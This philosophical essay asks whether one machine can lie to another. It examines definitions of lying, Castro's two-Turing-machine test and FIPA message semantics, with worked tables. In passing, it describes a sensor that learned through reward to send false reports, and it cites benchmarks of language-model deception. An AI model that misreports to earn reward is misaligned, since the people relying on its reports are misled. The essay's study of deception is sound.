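# Whether one machine can lie to another, and how machine lying could be formally defined

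## The question and the terms it needs

Most philosophers start from the definition that to lie is to tell someone something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. Philosophers have argued about that definition since Augustine, who wrote a treatise on lying around the year 395. The question of whether a computer could ever lie is much newer. The philosopher John Morris devoted a 1976 paper to it, "Can computers ever lie?", and answered that computers can. The question now matters in practice because machines constantly send one another messages about temperatures, prices and positions, and act on them without a person checking. Some of these messages are false, mostly because of faults. Calling one a lie makes a further claim about the machine that sent it, and it is far from obvious what that claim could be. *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other* treats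 lying among software agents as a design problem and asks which protocols would reduce the incentive to lie. But a designer who wants to reduce lying has to know which messages count as lies.

Castro (2020), in *Lying, computers and self-awareness*, asks in what circumstances we would say that a computer has lied, to a person or to another computer, rather than whether computers can lie. He first considers an exchange between two machines. With no human listener to charitably supply missing meaning, whatever makes the message a lie must be found in the machines and in what passes between them.

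*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) is a precedent for this move. It replaces the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because answering the question from the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to running an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to bring about the wrong answer. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

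The machine in Turing's imitation game has to deceive the interrogator. Turing remarks that a well-programmed machine, if asked to do sums, will "deliberately introduce mistakes" chosen to confuse the interrogator, since its accuracy would give it away. A definition of machine lying has to explain what "deliberately" means for a machine, which Turing did not do.

Turing thought the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He also thought that nobody could abandon it altogether, because people would disagree about whether his substitute was fair. Castro's substitute invites the same disagreement, because one could define "machine A has lied to machine B" in various precise ways, many of which would describe something other than lying. At the end of the paper, Castro returns to the question of whether a machine can lie and concludes that it cannot, because a liar must know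 that it is lying.

Turing's substitution needs a human judge, whereas in Castro's definition of lying a second machine does the judging. Castro had argued in earlier work that the imitation game depends so heavily on the judge's authority that it becomes undecidable once anyone questions that authority.

### Four conditions on a human lie

Any definition of machine lying needs a human standard to be judged against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) divides the traditional definition into four conditions. In one of its examples, which meets all four, Sophie has homework but tells Nicole that she has none. Sophie makes a statement (the statement condition) to Nicole, who can understand it (the addressee condition). She believes the statement is false (the untruthfulness condition), and she intends Nicole to believe it (the intention condition).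 Sophie has lied even if Nicole doesn't believe her, because a lie does not have to succeed.

The statement condition distinguishes lying from other kinds of pretence. An unmarried woman who wears a wedding ring may deceive people, but she does not lie, because she states nothing. Convention determines what counts as a statement, so a nod, a line of Morse code or a prearranged silence can qualify. This helps the case for machine lying, since machine messages are often as simple as a nod. Most philosophers also distinguish lying from misleading. Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?* illustrates the difference with a doctor whose dying patient asks about her son. The doctor saw the son in good health yesterday but knows he has since been killed. "He's fine" would be a lie. "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would mislead her just as badly, but it would not be a lie, because it is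 true and the doctor believes it.

Under the addressee condition, a speaker can lie only to someone they are addressing. Two gangsters who know that the FBI is tapping their telephone, and who discuss a midnight pick-up to send the agents the wrong way, therefore do not lie to the agents. In its usual form, the condition also requires the speaker to believe that the addressee is a person capable of understanding the statement. This excludes infants, who cannot understand it, as well as goldfish and, explicitly, robots, which are not persons. A customer who types false answers into a bank's cash dispenser can lie *through* the machine but not *to* it. Taken literally, then, the traditional definition rules out lying between machines, because neither the speaker nor the addressee is a person. Some philosophers reject the restriction, using the example of a householder who wakes at night, suspects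 burglars and shouts down the stairs that he is fetching a rifle he does not own. He seems to lie even if only the cat is there. A definition for machines has to drop the restriction too and let the addressee be anything that can take the message up, though what counts as taking it up is a separate question.

Whether a statement meets the untruthfulness condition depends only on what the speaker believes. If George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, he is not lying, even if he is wrong. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner named Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to have moved to the cemetery, and the soldiers find him. On the traditional view, Ibbieta lied even though what he said was true.

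The intention condition excludes some statements that the speaker believes false. Suppose a servant tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" when he believes she is. If he expects the visitor to understand only that the moment is inconvenient, he is using a polite code, and the traditional definition does not count his statement as a lie.

Philosophers dispute every one of these conditions, but two disputes matter most here. One is whether to add a fifth condition, that the statement actually be false. Under that condition, Ibbieta tried to lie and failed, while the traditional view counts his statement as a lie. Viebahn reports wide agreement that a definition should respect the intuitions of ordinary speakers where it can, and experiments mostly find that ordinary speakers call a case like Ibbieta's a lie, though the answers shift with the wording of the question. The traditional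 view also seems better for machines. With a falsity condition, whether a machine lied would depend on the state of something it has no contact with, even if its rules and stored data stayed the same.

The other dispute, over the intention condition, is harder. In a bald-faced lie, the speaker says something he believes is false when both sides know that nobody will be deceived. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Carson, a student who cheated in an examination tells the dean that he did not. The student knows that the dean knows he cheated, and that the dean punishes only those who confess. He does not intend the dean to believe him, yet most people want to call what he says a lie. If it is one, lying does not require an intention to deceive, and many philosophers have dropped that condition. Others have tried to save it by arguing either that the case involves some deception or that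 the student does not really assert anything. Fallis (2015) argues that no plausible account of deception makes bald-faced lies deceptive. *Bald-faced lying to institutions* (2024) agrees that genuine bald-faced lies are not deceptive, and argues that a speaker who tells one to an institution aims to manipulate it.

That last description fits machines well. Under the dean's policy, the student's words trigger a consequence whatever the dean thinks. A controller that opens a valve when a certain message arrives works in the same way. Anyone who keeps the intention condition for machines must therefore explain what it would mean for the controller to *believe* the message, beyond acting on it.

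A smaller disagreement about untruthfulness is whether a liar must believe the statement is false or merely not believe it is true. Carson holds that the weaker requirement is enough. On his view, someone who flatly says a bridge is safe, with no idea whether it is, would be lying.

Researchers who test language models, the programs behind chatbots, have inherited these choices. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, stays close to the traditional definition, treating a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is made with the intent that the receiver accept it. It scores honesty by comparing the model's statements with its beliefs. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) deliberately leaves out intention and defines deception as a misrepresentation that can bring about some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit.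 Its stated reason is that the field has not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to such models. The paper bases its approach on the work of animal behaviour researchers, who face the same difficulty.

### Morris's case that computers can lie

Morris set three requirements for lying, which he called modes. Mahon (2018), in *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying*, and Castro both quote them. In the assertoric mode, the liar must assert something, not just mouth words as one might when reading from a book. In the doxastic mode (from the Greek for belief), the liar must believe something that contradicts the words. In the volitional mode, the liar must want the listener to believe the words, much as a fraud conviction requires an intention to defraud. These are the statement, untruthfulness and intention conditions, except that Morris uses "assert" instead of "state"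 and includes the addressee in the phrase "his listener".

To show that a computer can lie, then, one must show that it can assert, believe and want. Castro describes how Morris argued for all three. Morris counted a printed sentence as the computer's assertion if a reader, in a context that gives the sentence meaning, can take it as one. For wanting, he looked to the programmer, who can build a bias into the program that serves as a sort of recorded volition. Belief was harder because a computer strictly obeys its program, so in Morris's view it always believes what it asserts and could never be untruthful. He got around this by letting the machine separate what it "intends" to do from what it announces as its intentions. A computer that is set to do one thing but prints that it will do another simulates the contradiction between belief and words. Morris therefore concluded that computers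 can lie.

Castro finds this too easy. If an assertion depends on how an outside reader interprets a printout, whether a computer has asserted anything varies with the reader. He considers it philosophically naive to say that a computer desires something because a programmer gave it a bias. He also maintains that a Turing machine cannot do the dissembling that Morris needed for the doxastic mode.

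The first two complaints seem right. In Morris's account, the asserting happens in the reader and the wanting in the programmer, so it is hard to see why the liar is the machine rather than the programmer who used it. The third mode deserves more consideration. Morris located the untruthfulness in a mismatch within one machine between what it is set to do and what it announces. That mismatch can exist without anyone outside interpreting it, although someone must still determine what the announcement means.

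Mahon adds a historical point that further weakens Morris's position. Soon after 1976, several philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, argued that to assert something is already to invite the hearer to trust that one believes it. If so, the volitional mode is redundant, and the assertoric mode takes over much of its role. It is not obvious that a printout invites anyone's trust just because a reader can construe it as a sentence.

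### What a Turing machine is

Castro's other complaint is that Morris never asked what a computer fundamentally is. The standard answer is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that Turing described in 1936 to prove that no general procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is derivable.

The machine has a tape, as long as it needs, divided into squares. Each square holds one symbol from a finite alphabet or is blank. The machine looks at one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. A state is a label that determines which rules apply next. The rules form a finite list called the rule table. For a given state and symbol, the table alone determines what the machine writes in the square, which way it moves and which state comes next. If the table has no rule for the current state and symbol, the machine halts.

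Here is a rule table for a machine that copies a one-letter note into a one-letter message. C stands for cold, H for hot, and E marks the end of the message.

| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | C | C | right | cold-1 |
| start | H | H | right | hot-1 |
| cold-1 | blank | C | right | cold-2 |
| hot-1 | blank | H | right | hot-2 |
| cold-2 | blank | E | right | stop |
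| hot-2 | blank | E | right | stop |

Suppose the tape begins with C in the first square and blanks after it. The run takes three steps:

1. In state *start* the machine reads C, leaves C in place, moves right and goes into state *cold-1*.
2. It reads a blank, writes C, moves right and goes into state *cold-2*.
3. It reads a blank, writes E, moves right and goes into state *stop*.

The table has no row for *stop*, so the machine halts with C, C, E on the tape. The first square holds its *record*, a stored value that guides what the machine does. The second square holds its *report*, the message for another machine.

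If the row for *cold-1* has the machine write H instead of C, the same tape ends as C, H, E, with a record of cold and a report of hot. The altered machine still follows its table exactly, so it is not broken. Turing distinguished two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently than its designers intended. An error of conclusion is a false output, such as a typed "0 = 1", and it can arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the symbols. Abstract machines by definition have no errors of functioning, so when a Turing machine produces a false report, the cause is either what was on its tape or what is in its table.

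Castro departs from the standard account of Turing machines in two ways. First, he divides each step into three look-ups. The old state and the symbol read determine the new state; the symbol read and the *new* state determine the symbol written; the symbol written and the new state determine the movement. Second, he calls a task non-computable if the machine, to the best of our knowledge, never stops. This is looser than the usual definition, in which a problem is uncomputable only if no Turing machine can solve it. A machine can compute a sequence without ever stopping, as does the four-rule machine in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever.

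Such a small device can stand in for computers in general because of the Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept. It holds that whatever any computer can compute, some Turing machine can compute too. Castro extends his argument to neural networks on similar grounds, citing a proof that a network whose weights are rational numbers is equivalent in power to a Turing machine. The thesis covers what a machine computes but not how. Two machines can produce identical outputs by quite different internal processes, and that difference may matter a good deal for lying.

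### Nine cases

Nine variations of one small exchange are enough to distinguish the conditions. A sensor S monitors a tank and sends a controller R one of two messages, HOT or COLD. When R receives HOT, it normally opens a cooling valve. S also keeps a record of the tank's temperature, which it uses to set how often it takes readings. It takes one every second while the record is HOT and one every minute while the record is COLD. The tank is cold in all nine cases.

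| Case | S's record | S sends | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Honest report | COLD | COLD | S copies its record into the message. |
| 2. Broken sensor | HOT | HOT | The probe is faulty. S copies the wrong record faithfully. |
| 3. Opposite code | COLD | HOT | In S's code HOT stands for cold. R uses the ordinary code. |
| 4. Programmer's rule | COLD | HOT | A programmer has fixed S to send HOT when its record is COLD. |
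| 5. Learned rule | COLD | HOT | In training S earned a reward whenever R opened the valve, and it came to send HOT. |
| 6. Guess | none | HOT | S has no record and picks a message at random. |
| 7. Relay | none of its own | HOT | Another machine sends S a false HOT, and S passes it on. |
| 8. Ignored report | COLD | HOT | S misreports its record, but the designers built both machines to ignore the report. |
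| 9. Accidental truth | HOT | COLD | The probe is faulty and S misreports the wrong record, so the message is true. |

Several of these cases have human counterparts. The broken sensor corresponds to George's claim about weapons of mass destruction, and the accidental truth corresponds to Ibbieta's statement. The guess resembles the person who vouches for a bridge without knowing anything about it, so whether it counts as a lie depends on how strictly one takes the untruthfulness condition. In the relay, S may only be a thing through which somebody else lies, like the cash dispenser. The ignored report is the closest a pair of machines comes to a bald-faced lie, but the match is imperfect because the dean acts on what the student says, while R does nothing.

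People are most inclined to say that S lies when it follows the programmer's rule or the learned rule, and its behavior in both cases gives that description some support. S sends HOT but keeps taking one reading a minute, as it does for a cold tank. Its message differs from its record, and it acts on the record. This doesn't settle whether S *means* anything by the message. A defender of Morris could point to the programmer in the first case, but no programmer wrote the learned rule.

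An engineer who saw only the tank and the wire could sort the nine cases into just two groups. The honest report and the accidental truth would both show a cold tank and the message COLD, and the other seven would all look like false alarms. Access to S's memory would help, because it would show that the message matches the record in the case of the broken sensor but not in the case of the accidental truth. But the opposite code, the programmer's rule, the learned rule and the ignored report would still look the same, each with a record of COLD and a message of HOT. To tell those four apart, the engineer would have to find out which code each machine uses, how S came by its rule, and what R does when the message arrives.

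## Castro's definition of a lie between two Turing machines

To separate the nine cases, the engineer had to examine the sensor as well as the wire. Castro's test assumes much fuller access. A second Turing machine, the checking machine, receives a log of everything the first one does and has to decide from it whether the first has lied. Castro uses a machine for this to keep "a certain objectivity", and he compares it to the way one person watches another for signs of lying.

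### Three rules and a second tape

Castro's Definition 1 describes an ordinary Turing machine, except that each step takes three look-ups instead of one. A next-state rule gives the new state, then a writing rule gives the symbol to write and a movement rule gives the move. The writing and movement rules both use the new state, so the old state affects what the machine writes and where it moves only through the new one. Castro presents this form as equivalent to the usual one, and it is, though some machines need extra states to fit it. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a machine for adding two numbers that erases a 1 as it enters its second state but leaves other 1s unchanged while it stays there. A writing rule that depends only on the 1 and the new state cannot do both. Splitting the second state into two fixes this, and the same method works for any machine.

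The first machine and the checking machine must share an alphabet, a set of states and a set of movements. Both tables must consist of these three kinds of rule, but the rules may differ. Castro likens the pair to people who share a "computational Culture" but hold different views on the same topics.

A device attached to the first machine then records on a second tape, in order, each symbol the machine reads, each symbol it writes, and each movement, marked as R, L or N (for no movement). It does not record the machine's states, so the checking machine has to infer them by using its own rules backwards.

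Suppose the second tape shows that the first machine read *a*, wrote *b* and made the move *m*. The checking machine searches its writing rules for a state in which reading *a* leads to writing *b*. It then searches its movement rules for a state in which the symbol *b* leads to the move *m*. The first machine was in the same state when it wrote and moved, so the two inferred states should match. Under Definition 2, the first machine has lied to the checking machine if the checking machine outputs an expression meaning that it found no rules in its own table for which the two states match.

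More than one state may fit a given symbol or move, so the definition is clearer in terms of sets. Let *A* be the set of states that fit the written symbol and *B* the set of states that fit the move, both according to the checking machine's rules. The verdict is "lie" exactly when *A* and *B* share no members.

### Working the test by hand

Suppose the checking machine has two states, *p* and *q*, and these four rules:

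| | In state *p* | In state *q* |
|---|---|---|
| On reading 0 | write 1 | write 0 |
| On symbol 1, just written | move right | move left |

If the first machine reads 0, writes 1 and moves right, both the written 1 and the move indicate state *p*, so the machine passes. If it reads 0, writes 1 and moves left, the written 1 still indicates *p* but the move indicates *q*. No single state is consistent with both, so the machine has lied under Castro's definition.

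A third machine might read 0, write 1 and stand still. The checking machine has no rule for standing still after writing 1, so *B* is empty and the verdict is again "lie". A missing rule in the checking machine's table therefore leads to a verdict of "lie" for the machine being examined.

Castro mislabels the state that the checking machine infers from the writing and movement rules, calling it the first machine's initial state. Definition 1 ties both rules to the new state. The error is easy to correct, because the rules refer to the same state and it still makes sense to require that the two inferences agree. Even after the correction, however, the test doesn't use the next-state rule.

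Leaving that rule out has a serious consequence. Recall the machine that copies a one-letter note into a one-letter message, and the altered version that ends with a record of cold and a report of hot. Give the checking machine the honest table and let it examine the altered machine's three steps:

1. The altered machine reads C, leaves it and moves right. The state *cold-1* explains both the symbol and the move.
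2. It reads a blank, writes H and moves right. Under the honest table, a machine writes H on a blank as it enters *hot-2*, and it moves right in that state too, so *hot-2* explains both.
3. It reads a blank, writes E and moves right. The state *stop* explains both.

Every step passes, so Definition 2 as written does not classify the machine as lying, even though a machine that stores one value and sends the opposite is an obvious candidate. The sequence of steps reveals the difference, because no machine following the honest table can go from *cold-1* to *hot-2*.

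The natural repair is to also require that each inferred state follow from the previous one by the checking machine's next-state rules, beginning from that machine's starting state. The checking machine then in effect runs its own table on the same input and compares the two runs step by step. This is close to the strategy Castro outlines, in which the checking machine acts on the same symbols by its own rules and looks for a divergence. Under this requirement, the altered machine fails at the second step, where it would have written C if it had followed the honest table.

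### An honest machine that fails

A machine might work through a list from right to left, marking each item by changing a 0 to a 1. When it finds an unmarked item, it reads 0, enters state *q*, writes 1 and moves left. The checking machine with the four rules above infers *p* from the written symbol and *q* from the move. It therefore concludes that the first machine has lied, even if every mark is accurate and the mismatch reflects only the direction in which that machine works.

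Castro sees part of this difficulty. If the first machine's procedure were truly inconsistent, it might seem that the machine could not have computed anything. He replies that the inconsistency is only relative. By the first machine's rules, one state explains both the symbol and the move, and the conflict appears only when the checking machine interprets the same behaviour by different rules. The checking machine tests only whether what it observes is consistent with its own table, not whether there is consistency in every conceivable situation.

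Which machine counts as the liar can therefore depend on which one does the checking. Suppose the right-to-left machine checks, using a table that mirrors the first one. On reading 0, it writes 1 in state *q* and 0 in state *p*. After writing 1, it moves left in *q* and right in *p*. When it checks a machine that reads 0, writes 1 and moves right, it infers *q* from the symbol and *p* from the move. Each machine has therefore lied according to the other's table, and neither table determines which machine is right.

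Castro stipulates that someone outside the two machines declares the checking machine truthful and makes its "algorithmic point of view" authoritative. He connects this with the role of social agreement in what people accept as true, and says he will not pursue where such authority comes from. Stopping there is awkward because he had criticised Morris for letting a computer's assertions depend on an outside reader. The checking machine can run its procedure without anyone's judgment, but someone must use judgment to choose that machine, and the verdict depends on the choice.

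The problem also arises outside toy examples, because two machines can do the same job by different steps. Van Zelst (2008) points out in *Modeling Computer Viruses* that whether two Turing machines count as equivalent depends on what an observer can see. They are functionally equivalent if they compute the same function, so an observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell them apart. They are tape-equivalent if the contents of their tapes also match after every move. The linked version of Castro's test is stricter still, since the second tape also records how the head moves.

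Addition provides an example. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *n* + 1 consecutive 1s represent the number *n*, so the tape for 3 + 4 holds four 1s, a 0 and five 1s. The encyclopedia's machine erases the first 1, changes the 0 to a 1, then goes back to the left and erases one more 1. This leaves eight 1s, which represent 7. Another machine could change the 0 to a 1 first and then erase the last two 1s, which would also leave eight.

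Suppose the checking machine has the encyclopedia's table, adapted to Castro's format. Under Definition 2 as written, the second adder passes for ten steps. On the eleventh, it reads the 0 beyond the last 1, leaves it unchanged and moves left. The checking machine has no rule for moving left after a 0, so the verdict is "lie". With the states linked, the second adder fails on its first step, because it leaves a 1 that the encyclopedia's machine would have erased. In both cases, a machine that adds correctly is judged to be lying.

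### Why a learning machine would do worse

Castro discusses inductive Turing machines when considering whether a checking machine could avoid such mistakes by learning the first machine's rules. An inductive Turing machine receives larger and larger samples of a function's behaviour and makes a series of guesses at a program that computes it. In the computer scientist E. Mark Gold's 1965 account, the machine succeeds if, after some finite point, every guess is the same correct program.

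Castro thinks an inductive machine would be a worse checker than an ordinary Turing machine. Its early guesses are generally wrong, so they will differ from the output of the machine it is examining, and it will wrongly find a lie within a few steps. To check correctly, it would have to stop learning and behave like an ordinary Turing machine with a fixed table.

A learner of this kind cannot hold back its verdict until its guesses have settled, because it cannot tell when they have settled and its verdicts have become reliable. Even when it reaches the right program, it gets no sign that it has done so, and as far as it can tell, the next piece of data may force another change.

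Castro could have made a stronger argument. A successful learner would have a program that reproduces the first machine's behaviour, so the first machine would never diverge from it. The better the learner did, the fewer lies it would detect, even in a machine designed to mislead. Castro's test needs a checking machine that follows its own rules rather than learning another machine's, which is why he insists that the procedure does not identify the first machine's program.

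### The nine cases

The copying machine can stand in for the sensor S. The first square of its tape holds the record and the second holds the report, with C for cold and H for hot. The checking machine has the honest copying table. In the relay, the incoming message takes the place of a record. For the guess, the first square is blank and the machine moves past it before it writes H. (A Turing machine cannot pick at random, but the test would see the same steps.)

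| Case | First square | Report | Definition 2 as written | With the states linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Honest report | C | C | passes | passes |
| 2. Broken sensor | H | H | passes | passes |
| 3. Opposite code | C | H | passes | lie |
| 4. Programmer's rule | C | H | passes | lie |
| 5. Learned rule | C | H | passes | lie |
| 6. Guess | blank | H | lie | lie |
| 7. Relay | H | H | passes | passes |
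| 8. Ignored report | C | H | passes | lie |
| 9. Accidental truth | H | C | passes | lie |

As written, the definition counts only the guess as a lie, and it does so because the honest table has no rule for leaving a blank square blank. The linked version does much better. It does not count the broken sensor's output as a lie, because the sensor faithfully copied a wrong record, and it counts the accidental truth as a lie, as the traditional definition would.

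Castro's definition still gives the wrong verdict on the opposite code, where S tells the truth in its own code, because the checking machine compares symbols without access to their meanings. The definition also gives the same verdict on the ignored report, the programmer's rule and the learned rule, because the second tape doesn't record what R does with a message.

These results also depend on giving the checking machine a table that copies the record correctly. If the manufacturer had built the programmer's rule into every unit, including the checking machine, the sensor that sends HOT from a cold record would match the checking machine step for step and pass. Castro's definition would instead count a sensor that copied its record correctly as lying.

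### Lying or disagreeing

Even so, the procedure has advantages over Morris's account. A machine can carry it out, because a checking machine with *k* states needs to try at most *k* writing rules and *k* movement rules for each step. Anyone with the second tape and the checking machine's table can repeat the test and must reach the same verdict. The definition also doesn't use words such as "believe", "want" or "intend", so people can apply it without first deciding whether a machine has a mind.

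Definition 2 leaves those words out and puts nothing in their place. It has no counterpart to any of the four conditions on a human lie that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists. The first machine doesn't have to make a statement, because it doesn't have to send a message. It doesn't have to address the checking machine either, because the attached device fills the second tape whatever the first machine does. The checking machine is like the FBI agents on the gangsters' telephone line, who overhear a conversation that isn't addressed to them. Definition 2 still describes the first machine as having lied "to" the checking machine.

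The test also requires access that a hearer does not have. The controller R receives only HOT. If it could follow every symbol the sensor read and wrote, it could read the record directly and would not need the report. This matters because Definition 2 makes detection part of what a lie is, so that the first machine has lied if the checking machine outputs that verdict. Taken literally, this means that a machine has lied only if the checking machine catches it, whereas a person can lie whether or not the lie deceives anyone.

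The test also cannot separate a lie from a mistake. CFCUL's *Can a computer lie?* (2020), the abstract of a talk that presents the same two-machine procedure, classifies a machine that has merely missed the truth as malfunctioning, not lying. Yet if a programmer types "left" for "right" in one row of a machine's table, the machine may read 0, write 1 and move left, leaving the same trace that a machine built to mislead could produce. The four-rule checking machine will classify this as a lie.

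At the start of the next part of the paper, Castro makes the most damaging concession himself: his definition applies equally well to two agents who simply disagree, and could also be used to define disagreement. He suggests that lying might be a particular kind of disagreement, distinguished by the liar's knowledge that it is lying. The concession seems right, but the definition may instead be missing a condition about belief. Lying usually differs from disagreement in that the speaker doesn't believe what he says, and this can be true even if he doesn't know in any elaborate sense that he is lying.

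Castro suggests that his notion of relative consistency could help connect belief with computation. But in his setup, the table that supplies the standard belongs to the checking machine. If that table represents anyone's beliefs, they are those of the machine that has supposedly been lied to, whereas the untruthfulness condition concerns the liar's beliefs.

Augustine's *On Lying* places the conflict within the liar, who thinks one thing and expresses another, in words or signals, which is why people call his heart "double". Someone who says something false that he believes is true may be rash, but he is not lying, because he is to be judged by "the sense of his own mind" and not by how things are. On this view, a disagreement with another person, even an authority, is evidence of a lie only if it also reveals a disagreement within the speaker.

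The linked test did as well as it did on the nine cases because the report matches the record in the honest table, so a sensor that departed from the table also sent something other than what it had stored. The two adders differ only in method, with no mismatch between a record and a report. The test still classified that difference as a lie, although nobody had been told anything false.

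## When one machine tells another something

To lie, a machine must first make a statement, which neither adder did. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) counts computer programs among the agents that can do this. Its logic expresses the statement and addressee conditions with one symbol, which means that one agent communicates a sentence to another by any method, linguistic or not. Anyone who applies that logic to a sensor still has to explain why the signal HOT states that the tank is hot. R could also learn the temperature from the sensor's casing, which warms up when the tank does but doesn't state anything.

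A machine can mislead without stating anything. *Group Assertions and Group Lies* (Marsili, 2023) discusses the "defeat device" that Volkswagen developed to cheat emissions tests by changing how its cars' engines ran. In Marsili's account, the lies were the company's claims about its emissions and its later denial that it had cheated.

### A reader takes it as a statement

Morris holds that a computer's printout is an assertion if a reader can take it as one. Castro grants that this describes what happens when people talk to a chatbot. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari 2025) quotes an argument from the philosophers Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller that also supports treating computer output as assertion. If an airport employee makes an assertion by announcing something over a loudspeaker, they ask, why doesn't a computer that makes the same announcement? They argue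 that the message has the same function and that passengers gain knowledge from it in the same way.

Two machines receiving the same message can illustrate Castro's objection that this answer rests on the reader's authority. Suppose S is wired to two controllers, one that uses the ordinary code and one that interprets HOT as cold. On this answer, when S sends HOT, it tells one controller that the tank is hot and the other that it is cold. If S's record is COLD, the same message both contradicts the record and agrees with it. Each controller's interpretation shows only that it received a message, so deciding which one understood S correctly requires some other standard, and that standard would then determine what S stated.

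### A protocol fixes the meaning

Engineers usually supply such a standard in advance. An agent communication language is a set of message types with agreed meanings, for programs built by different companies and acting for different users. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, or FIPA (2002), a body of companies and universities, published the standard most relevant here. A FIPA message names its sender, its receiver and the kind of act it performs, such as *inform*, *request* or *refuse*. It also identifies an "ontology", the vocabulary that defines the terms in its content. The sensor's HOT would be an *inform* message with the content "the tank is hot".

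FIPA defines *inform* by what must hold before a machine performs the act and by the effect the act is for. Write *p* for the content. S can inform R that *p* only if:

- S believes *p*; and
- S does not believe that R already has a view about *p*, meaning that R believes it, disbelieves it or is uncertain about it.

The effect of the act, if it succeeds, is that R believes *p*. Under FIPA's general rules, a machine that intends to perform an act also intends its effect, and a machine that observes an act may believe that the lasting preconditions hold. When R receives the message, it may therefore conclude that S believes the tank is hot and wants R to believe it too. Whether R believes it depends on how much R trusts S's sincerity and reliability.

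The standard combines a speaker, an addressee and an intention in a single message type, which is most of what a definition of lying needs, but it also requires sincerity. Suppose S sends the *inform* while its record is COLD, and suppose the record is what S believes. On a strict reading, S has not informed R of anything, because a machine can inform another of *p* only if it believes *p*. S has sent a message that only has the form of an *inform*, and R wrongly believes that S has informed it. On a looser reading, S did inform R and broke the rules by doing so. The looser reading is more useful for defining lies, because it keeps the meaning of the message the same whatever the sender believes. A lie in FIPA's language is then an *inform* whose sender believes the content is false.

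Critics thought the sincerity requirement made such languages unusable for many of their intended uses. Sakama and colleagues quote a complaint about Arcol, the language on which FIPA based its own. Agents that use Arcol must be sincere and may assume that others are too, which, according to the complaint, rules it out for electronic commerce and any kind of negotiation. For example, a buying program that can pay $100 might report that its limit is $80. The seller's program has to respond, but under the official meaning of the message, the buyer believes its limit is $80.

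The computer scientist Munindar Singh raised a more basic problem in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1999), which argues that nobody can uniformly determine the beliefs of agents that different people have built in different ways. If so, nobody can check whether a sender has met the sincerity condition, which makes the condition of limited use as a standard. Singh's *Service-Oriented Computing* (2018) still describes FIPA's definitions as assuming sincerity and cooperation. Working software did not necessarily apply those definitions. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* explains that JADE, a platform for running such agents, does not explicitly take the meanings of FIPA messages into account, which is why its developers wrote an add-on.

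The condition about R's existing views also causes problems. If S sends HOT every second and expects R to believe the first message, none of the later ones is an *inform*. A bald-faced lie would violate both conditions, since the sender disbelieves the content and knows that the receiver already has a view on it.

FIPA is more helpful with the relay, in which S passes on a false HOT and has no record of its own. The standard allows two kinds of proxy. A strong proxy performs the *inform* itself, so it must believe the content before passing it on. A weak proxy reports only that the original sender intends the receiver to be informed. If S is a weak proxy, its message is true even though the tank is cold. A bare HOT does not show which kind of proxy S is, so the protocol would have to specify it.

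A protocol also settles what S has stated when it uses the opposite code. If the shared standard assigns "hot" to HOT, then S has stated that the tank is hot. This is still not a lie, because S's own rules use HOT as the signal for cold, much as a traveller might learn the local words for "yes" and "no" the wrong way round. Identifying a lie therefore requires knowing both what the protocol assigns to a message and what the sender's own rules connect with it. Some machines have no protocol, because their signals emerged in training.

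### Use fixes the meaning

Philosophers and economists use signalling games to study how signals acquire meaning without prior agreement. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and acts on it. If both benefit when the receiver correctly infers the state, they can settle into a pattern in which each signal corresponds to a state.

Suppose the tank is hot half the time. S sends HOT whenever the tank is hot and in one out of five cold cases. In 100 typical readings, S sends HOT 50 times when the tank is hot and 10 times when it is cold. When R receives HOT, the probability that the tank is hot rises from 0.5 to 50/60, or about 0.83. More generally, if S sends HOT in a fraction *e* of cold cases, the probability becomes 1/(1 + *e*).

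| What S does when the tank is cold | HOT messages in 100 readings | Probability of hot after HOT |
|---|---|---|
| Never sends HOT | 50 | 1.00 |
| Sends HOT one time in five | 60 | 0.83 |
| Always sends HOT | 100 | 0.50 |

In the bottom row, HOT leaves the probability where it started, and R might as well disconnect the wire.

The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* uses games like this to set out a puzzle. If the meaning of a signal is just the way it changes the receiver's probabilities, then HOT in the middle row means "hot with probability 0.83", which is accurate. If S begins to send HOT more often from a cold tank, the probability in that meaning falls to match, and the message is accurate again. On this definition, S can never state anything false, because its own behaviour determines what its signals mean.

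The essay's main example is a firefly looking for a mate in a place that holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing otherwise. At first, only mates flash, but then predators evolve the same flash. Once the fireflies' expectations adjust, a flash means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. When a predator flashes, the firefly's estimate of the probability of a predator therefore rises from 1/6 to 1/3, which is closer to the truth. Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, whom the essay quotes, accept that the predator's signal is therefore not really deceptive.

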